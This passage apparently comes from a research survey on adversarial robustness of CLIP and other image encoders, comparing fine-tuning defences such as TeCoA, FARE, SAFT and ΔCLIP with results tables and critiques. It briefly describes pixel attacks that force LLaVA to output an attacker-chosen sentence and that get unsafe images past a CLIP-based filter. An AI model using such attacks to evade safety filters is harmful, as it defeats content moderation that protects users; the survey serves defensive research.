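Li, Togo and colleagues then trained only the final layer on the edited pictures and averaged it with the original layer, as in WiSE-FT, using a = 0.3. As a comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks with ordinary augmentation such as flips, crops and random changes of brightness and contrast. On a separate set of difficult real photographs, top-5 accuracy averaged over the four classes was:

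| Network | Before | Ordinary augmentation | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 64.2% |

Counterfactual training did best for all three networks, beating ordinary augmentation by one to four points. Many of the published percentages match test sets of only 65 to 80 photographs per class, so a single photograph can change a score by more than a point. The networks could also have gained by becoming more likely to answer "howler monkey" for any image. Ordinary augmentation should have had the same effect if it used the same classes, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain, but results for the other ImageNet classes would have settled the question.

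A network trained and tested on edits from one generator can learn patterns specific to that generator instead of learning to ignore the background. This may have inflated the ResNet-18's improvement on *ImageNet-D* after training on similar generated pictures. Li, Togo and colleagues avoid this problem by using only real photographs in the final tests. One of their test sets still overlaps with training because it contains the photographs they edited, so the table above uses the separate set.

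However, because the evaluation avoids generated test images, it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned ResNet-50 does better than 40.39% on edited howler monkeys, so the direct effect on attribute sensitivity is unknown. The ideal check would use new edits from a different generator and have people confirm the labels.

The experiment also can't show what web-scale pretraining contributes, because all three networks were trained on ImageNet-1K. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* applies a related idea to CLIP, but it uses masked photographs instead of generated edits and tests the fine-tuned model on natural distribution shifts.

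Neither approach searches for weaknesses again after the model has changed. Li, Togo and colleagues find weaknesses in the original network and train on them once, but an attacker would look for edits that still fool the retrained network.

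## Adversarial training of pretrained models and its effect on semantic changes

At every training step, adversarial training uses an attack to find the image in the perturbation set S(x) with the highest loss under the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on that image. This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, applied here to an image encoder u.

Published adversarial training methods for CLIP nearly always take S(x) to be an L∞ ball with a bound between 1/255 and 4/255. Changes this small cannot turn a red fox blue, so the training does not directly teach the model to resist recolouring. Resistance could still arise as a side effect, but the evidence from ImageNet-trained networks is mixed. L∞ training raised UA2 considerably, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost more accuracy on ImageNet-E than a normally trained one.

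### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs and leaves the text encoder alone. *Robust CLIP* writes its loss for an attacked image z with correct class y as

L_TeCoA = −ln( exp(cos(u(z), v(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(u(z), v(tₖ))) ),

where v(tₖ) is the embedding of the text for class k and the sum runs over ImageNet's classes. The attack turns u(z) away from "A photo of a red fox", and the update turns it back towards that text and away from the other 999.

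FARE, the method that *Robust CLIP* proposes, needs neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, u₀, and minimises

L_FARE = the maximum of ‖u(z) − u₀(x)‖² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The target for an attacked photograph is the point where the original CLIP put the clean one. Since x itself lies in the ball, a small loss also keeps the clean embedding close to its old position. An inequality connects this distance to zero-shot classification. For any text t,

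|cos(u(x), v(t)) − cos(u₀(x), v(t))| ≤ min(2/‖u₀(x)‖, 2/‖u(x)‖) · ‖u(x) − u₀(x)‖.

If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.1 apart, their cosine similarities with any class embedding differ by at most 0.02, so a class that led its nearest rival by more than 0.04 keeps its lead. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so u(z) can replace u(x) in it. If training succeeds, the attacked fox image gets the same label that the original CLIP gave the clean image.

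TeCoA's loss constrains only the choice among ImageNet's class names, so the embedding's relation to other texts, such as the names of car models, can change. The embedding's length can change too, because the loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. LLaVA also uses the length of CLIP's embeddings, so a TeCoA encoder can disrupt it. FARE constrains both length and direction, so a user can swap its encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest. One test used L∞ attacks with a bound of 4/255, designed to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice. They succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with a FARE encoder trained at that bound.

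FARE also preserves the original model's mistakes. If CLIP embeds a photograph of a yellow eggplant near lemons, FARE trains the new model to keep it there. Its loss doesn't penalise the model for using printed words as evidence of the class. TeCoA would pull the embedding of a correctly labelled yellow eggplant towards the right text, but only if its training set included such pictures.

*Robust CLIP* compares the two methods on CLIP ViT-L/14 after two epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet, which cost about 0.2% as much computing as CLIP's original training. The attacks are APGD-CE and APGD-T, the pair that exposed DINOv2's false robustness:

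| Encoder (training bound) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

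TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on, but FARE keeps more clean accuracy on other datasets. On a dataset of car models, for instance, CLIP scores 77.9%, FARE at the larger bound 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes from one dataset, PCAM. The task is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, which a model could achieve by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA both average about 31% at 4/255, but FARE still leads at 2/255.

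Web-scale pretraining gives no obvious advantage here. In the ImageNet-UA re-test, a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks kept 33.8% accuracy under the same two attacks at 4/255, about the same as FARE with a much larger encoder. The comparison is rough because the ResNet had labels and probably far more than two epochs of adversarial training. Longer or larger training might help CLIP more. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness in Both Domains* that FARE also works on the bigger ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 encoders at 2/255. They focus mainly on the text encoder, which neither method trains and which an attacker can sometimes fool by changing one character of a sentence.

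### Richer descriptions, same pixel bound

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method whose name suggests that it might close the gap to semantic attacks. The paper starts from a weakness in TeCoA, whose search for attacks targets only one text template per class. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attacked photographs of six ImageNet animals to reduce their similarity to "A photo of a …", and succeeded every time. The same attacks reduced similarity to fuller descriptions written by a language model, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, for only 64.8% of the images. When the measure also compared separate crops of each image, similarity fell for 28.6%.

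(A similarity that holds up doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the attack may have raised a rival class's similarity even more.)

Their method, SAFT, has a language model write several descriptions of each class and keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name. The attack then maximises

−(1/M) · Σₘ cos(u(x + δ), v(tₘ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1/255,

where t₁ to t_M are the descriptions of the correct class. Fine-tuning pulls the attacked image back towards all of them. "Semantic" therefore refers to the texts. The pictures change by at most one step per colour value, a quarter of the larger bound in *Robust CLIP*.

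Zhang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on 15 other datasets. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR are earlier fine-tuning methods, and SAFT's loss builds on TGA-ZSR's:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08% | 26.00% | 23.64% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42% | 27.54% | 26.69% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58% | 31.50% | 28.89% |
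| SAFT | 55.27% | 35.35% | 30.06% |

FARE had the best clean accuracy in this comparison, 58.68%, but only 17.88% under PGD. SAFT beat TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points under PGD but by only 1.17 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent gain disappeared under the stronger attack. On pet breeds, SAFT was less accurate than TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack (36.11% against 39.49%). When the fine-tuning used full ImageNet, PMG-AFT was the most robust method, but its clean accuracy was more than eight points lower than SAFT's.

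Descriptions could even make the colour problem worse. A language model's description of a red fox will probably include orange fur, and SAFT then trains the encoder to match that text. The training includes no foxes of other colours to offset this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues didn't test recoloured images, so whether the effect exists is unknown.

### An audit with words, hard photographs and green animals

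In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested how adversarial fine-tuning affects robustness to larger, visible changes. They tested 22 models: four standard CLIP models, six robust CLIP models (four FARE and two TeCoA), and four each from SigLIP 2, PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2. PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2 models join an image encoder to a language model.

The classification tests use three sets of difficult images. RTA-100 is a typographic set of 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories, each with a misleading word physically attached, for instance on a sticker. The second set consists of ImageNet photographs with wrong class names digitally printed on them. The third, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

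The third kind is closest to an attribute attack. A genetic algorithm starts with 20 prompts for each of ten animals, and an image generator makes pictures from them. A prompt scores well if a target classifier mislabels its pictures but CLIP still rates them as similar to a plain text such as "a photo of a cat". The algorithm combines and mutates the best prompts for eight generations. One resulting prompt describes two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. The evolved prompts fooled the target classifier more than 84% of the time. The final test has 100 pictures per animal.

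Jia and colleagues report a result of 38.25% for standard CLIP on these generated animals. They don't say outright whether this is accuracy or a loss of accuracy, but it is almost certainly accuracy, because their next sentence describes robust CLIP's scores elsewhere as "even lower accuracy". Guessing among ten animals would give 10%. If the figure were a loss of accuracy, CLIP would still be right on roughly 60% of the pictures, since it is nearly perfect on ordinary ten-class tests.

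Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below standard CLIP on both, although the robust and standard models had comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Robust CLIP was also weaker on the generated animals, according to the summary of the findings. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every test.

The ImageNet-A result has independent support. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, measured clean accuracy for the original CLIP ViT-L/14 and four fine-tuned versions:

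| Encoder (training bound) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 85.5% | 59.7% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 74.4% | 54.2% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 80.2% | 56.7% |

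FARE at the smaller bound lost one point on ImageNet and thirty on ImageNet-A, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the ImageNet-A drop. Accuracy on sketches and renditions barely fell, possibly because resisting small pixel changes requires the encoder to rely less on faint detail. That would matter little for sketches, which have bold outlines, but more for the many ImageNet-A photographs that show small objects in clutter. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may itself account for some of the loss, since ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's ImageNet-A accuracy by 13 points in Wortsman and colleagues' experiment.

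Large printed letters are easy to see, so training against faint changes at 4/255 does not teach the encoder to ignore them. The audit's heat maps, which estimate which parts of a picture influence the output, fit this explanation. In standard CLIP, the influence moves from the object to the printed word. Robust CLIP's maps are smoother, but the words still affect them. Jia and colleagues describe CLIP as relying too much on "local textures", but they mainly mean traces of text, so their description is not evidence about textures such as fur or bark.

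Switching off single attention heads, the small parallel units inside a transformer layer, gave similar results. On typographic images, certain heads responded strongly to the text, often when the model gave the wrong answer. The researchers found no such consistent pattern for ImageNet-A or the generated animals, and conclude that those failures are spread through the network. Pruning a few heads might therefore help against printed words but probably not against generated images such as a green dog.

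The audit also covers outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. SigLIP 2 came first in both. BLIP-2 was less sensitive to printed words when outlining objects, but it was poor at the task overall. The question-answering comparison is weak evidence about image encoders because CLIP's encoder was paired with an older language network and SigLIP's with Gemma 2, a modern language model. The language components could account for much of the difference.

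None of the 22 models is an ImageNet-trained classifier, so the results can show which pretrained models did better on green dogs, but not whether web-scale pretraining helped. SigLIP 2's lead could come from its data, loss or size. The genetic algorithm also wasn't run separately against each encoder. Every model was tested on the same pictures, as in a transfer attack, and a search aimed at SigLIP 2 might have found prompts that made it fail as often as the others.

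In the generated animal pictures, a prompt can also change colour, clothing, pose and weather together, so the cause of each error is unclear. CLIP was used to check that each picture still shows the right animal, and no human ratings are reported, so some pictures may not show a recognisable animal. This weakens the 38.25% as a measure of CLIP's real errors, but it affects the comparison between standard and robust CLIP less, because both were tested on the same pictures.

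### Closer to human judgements of similarity

A different test favours the robust encoders. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used collections in which people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others was more like it. A model "chooses" the picture whose embedding has the larger cosine with the reference. On NIGHTS, a set of generated images that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape and number of objects, the models agreed with people this often:

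| Encoder | Original | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | not applicable |

These results are for unattacked images, on which adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. TeCoA can't train DINO, which has no text encoder. The robust CLIP models also matched human judgements more often on BAPPS, a dataset of comparisons between small photo patches distorted in different ways. When an attacker could change the NIGHTS reference picture by 4/255, CLIP ViT-B/32's score fell to zero, while its FARE and TeCoA versions scored 71.8% and 79.1%. More attack steps barely lowered the robust models' scores, and the gradient-free Square Attack didn't lower them either, so gradient masking is unlikely.

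Croce and colleagues suggest that training against pixel attacks suppresses patterns with no meaning to people. They cite earlier findings that robust networks rely on shape more than texture, though they don't measure this for their own encoders. To show what the embeddings respond to, they started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. With standard CLIP, the result was noise, as in Galindo and Faria's experiments, while with the FARE encoder it was a recognisable version of the photograph.

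This is evidence that adversarial training makes the features more meaningful, but it doesn't contradict the audit. Colour is one of the things that vary in NIGHTS. A person asked whether a red or a blue fox is more like a picture of a red fox will choose the red one, and a good similarity measure should agree, whereas a classifier has to call both foxes. A model that agrees better with people on similarity could therefore be either more or less sensitive to colour.

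The advantage also shrinks after light fine-tuning on NIGHTS. The original ViT-B/32 then reached 94.8% and the FARE version 95.3%, while with ConvNeXt-B the original was ahead by 0.1 points. Standard CLIP's embeddings evidently contained most of the necessary information, but plain cosine similarity weighted it incorrectly.

Croce and colleagues tested unsafe-image detection by giving each new picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. Standard CLIP flagged 91.6% of unsafe pictures, but only 4.2% after L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The FARE encoder flagged 92.2% before the changes and 75.0% after them. The researchers did not test tinting or added patterns, which someone could also use to try to get a picture past the filter.

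### Adversarial training at web scale

TeCoA and FARE add a short correction to a model that learned without an attacker. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained a CLIP-style model on attacked images from the start, using DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion image-text pairs. In their model, ΔCLIP, the inner search changes the images in a batch so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to recover the right pairs:

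minimise over u the maximum of L_contrastive(x + δ, t) for ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training often needs five to ten times as much computation as standard training. To reduce this, the researchers began with images of 112 by 112 pixels and two PGD steps, then moved to 224 by 224 with three steps and 336 by 336 with four. They trained the text encoder beforehand on clean data and kept it frozen. Half the captions came from the web and half from a captioning model.

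The rows marked 4/255 give accuracy under attack at that bound:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, clean | 76.6% | 77.5% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 61.0% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels, clean | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 68.3% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 (4/255), at 4/255 | 35.4% | 2.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 30.9% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, at 4/255 | 60.0% | 21.6% | 42.9% | 81.5% | 57.4% |

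Under attack, ΔCLIP is twice as accurate as FARE on renditions, and its score is close to FARE's on clean images. Scale therefore helps against worst-case pixel changes when the training includes an attacker. Ordinary CLIP training on 400 million pairs never came close to this result. However, ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder, bigger input images and better captions than FARE, so the improvement can't be attributed to dataset size alone.

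It is harder to judge how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. ΔCLIP's clean ImageNet accuracy is close to that of OpenAI's CLIP, but DataComp's developers reported 79.2% for a smaller ViT-L/14 trained on the same collection without attacks. ΔCLIP's 31-point deficit on ImageNet-A resembles what happened to the fine-tuned encoders, but an ordinary CLIP trained on the LAION collection with a smaller encoder and smaller images also scored only 46.5% there. A matched version of ΔCLIP trained without attacks would show how much of the deficit comes from adversarial training.

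Wang, Xie and colleagues evaluated classification, captioning, question answering, reasoning, hallucination and targeted pixel attacks, but none of these tests searches over colours, textures or attributes. AdvXL, an earlier project from 2024 by an overlapping team, trained image classifiers on adversarially perturbed DataComp images. Its main reported gains were against attacks bounded in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, which all limit pixel changes.

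One observation does extend beyond pixel-level changes. When Wang, Xie and colleagues ran ordinary L∞ attacks on a version of LLaVA with ΔCLIP's encoder and further adversarial training, the attacks began to draw words on the images, although nothing in the attacks specified text. With meaningless patterns less effective, writing was apparently an efficient way to change the output. The examples are qualitative, but they agree with the audit's finding that adversarial training removes one weakness without stopping models from reading text in images.

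Colour could behave in the same way. A perturbation bounded at 4/255 can erase a faint texture but hardly affects the overall orange of a fox, so colour remains a dependable cue during adversarial training. Captions that mention colour further encourage reliance on it, as they may for ordinary CLIP, so the model might learn to rely on colour more than before. In 2019, Yin and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks did worse on fog and reduced contrast, which are smooth changes across the whole image. However, Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 networks, adversarially trained against pixel perturbations, resisted their recolouring attack well. These results could both be right, because the recolouring attack allowed far smaller shifts than it takes to turn a fox blue.

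### Training on coloured patterns

The min-max problem does not require S(x) to be an L∞ ball. A defender could include recolourings in S(x) and use FARE's loss to pull the embedding of each recoloured image towards that of the original. The model might then lose the ability to tell a red apple from a green one, which many users of CLIP need, and it would have learned to ignore only the colour changes in the training set.

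Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s, already trained on ImageNet, for three epochs with semi-transparent geometric masks laid over half the photographs. The first was trained on a single mask shape in one colour scheme, the second on that shape in two schemes, and the third on random shapes in both schemes. The networks became more robust to new mask structures but not to new colours.

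People could still recognise the objects behind the masks. In a separate check with ten easy classes, six participants stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque masks. The training experiment has limited bearing on CLIP because it used ImageNet-trained networks and didn't search for masks adapted to them during training. Such a search would have covered more colours. But an attacker who can choose the colours needs only one range that training missed, and three epochs with two colour schemes evidently missed many.

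### Counterattacks at test time

Another kind of defense leaves CLIP's weights alone and changes the incoming picture. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little, as if the attack had settled it in a stable but wrong place. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) measures this movement relative to the embedding's length. If the ratio is below 0.2, it searches for a further change

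δ = the maximiser of ‖u(x + δ) − u(x)‖, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255,

which pushes the embedding away from where the attacker left it. If the ratio is higher, the method stops and adds only random noise. It needs no labels, since it looks for distance from the current embedding in any direction.

TTC performs poorly against stronger attacks. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, report that its accuracy averages 6.8% on ten datasets after 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Their method, MAC, counterattacks both the image and a randomly altered copy, adjusts the strength of the counterattack to the apparent damage, and averages the class scores. It reaches 45.2% accuracy in the same test and 47.4% under AutoAttack.

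In both tests, the attacker targeted plain CLIP without accounting for the defense. Kim and Um also ran an adaptive attack, which computes gradients through MAC's steps, and accuracy fell to 17.5%. That is well above the zero of undefended CLIP, but it is the only one of the three figures that approximates MAC's worst case, and a better adaptive attack could lower it further. Two rival methods scored higher under this attack, at 36.2% and 29.8%, but it was designed for MAC, so the ranking means little. Xing and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have broken earlier test-time defenses.

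Neither paper tests recoloured or retextured images, and there is little reason to expect the method to work on them. TTC starts its counterattack when it detects the unusual stability under noise that iterative pixel attacks produce. A photograph of a fox turned blue by a smooth colour mapping may respond to noise much like any other photograph, in which case the counterattack would not start. Even if it did, it would push the embedding away from its current position but not specifically towards "red fox".
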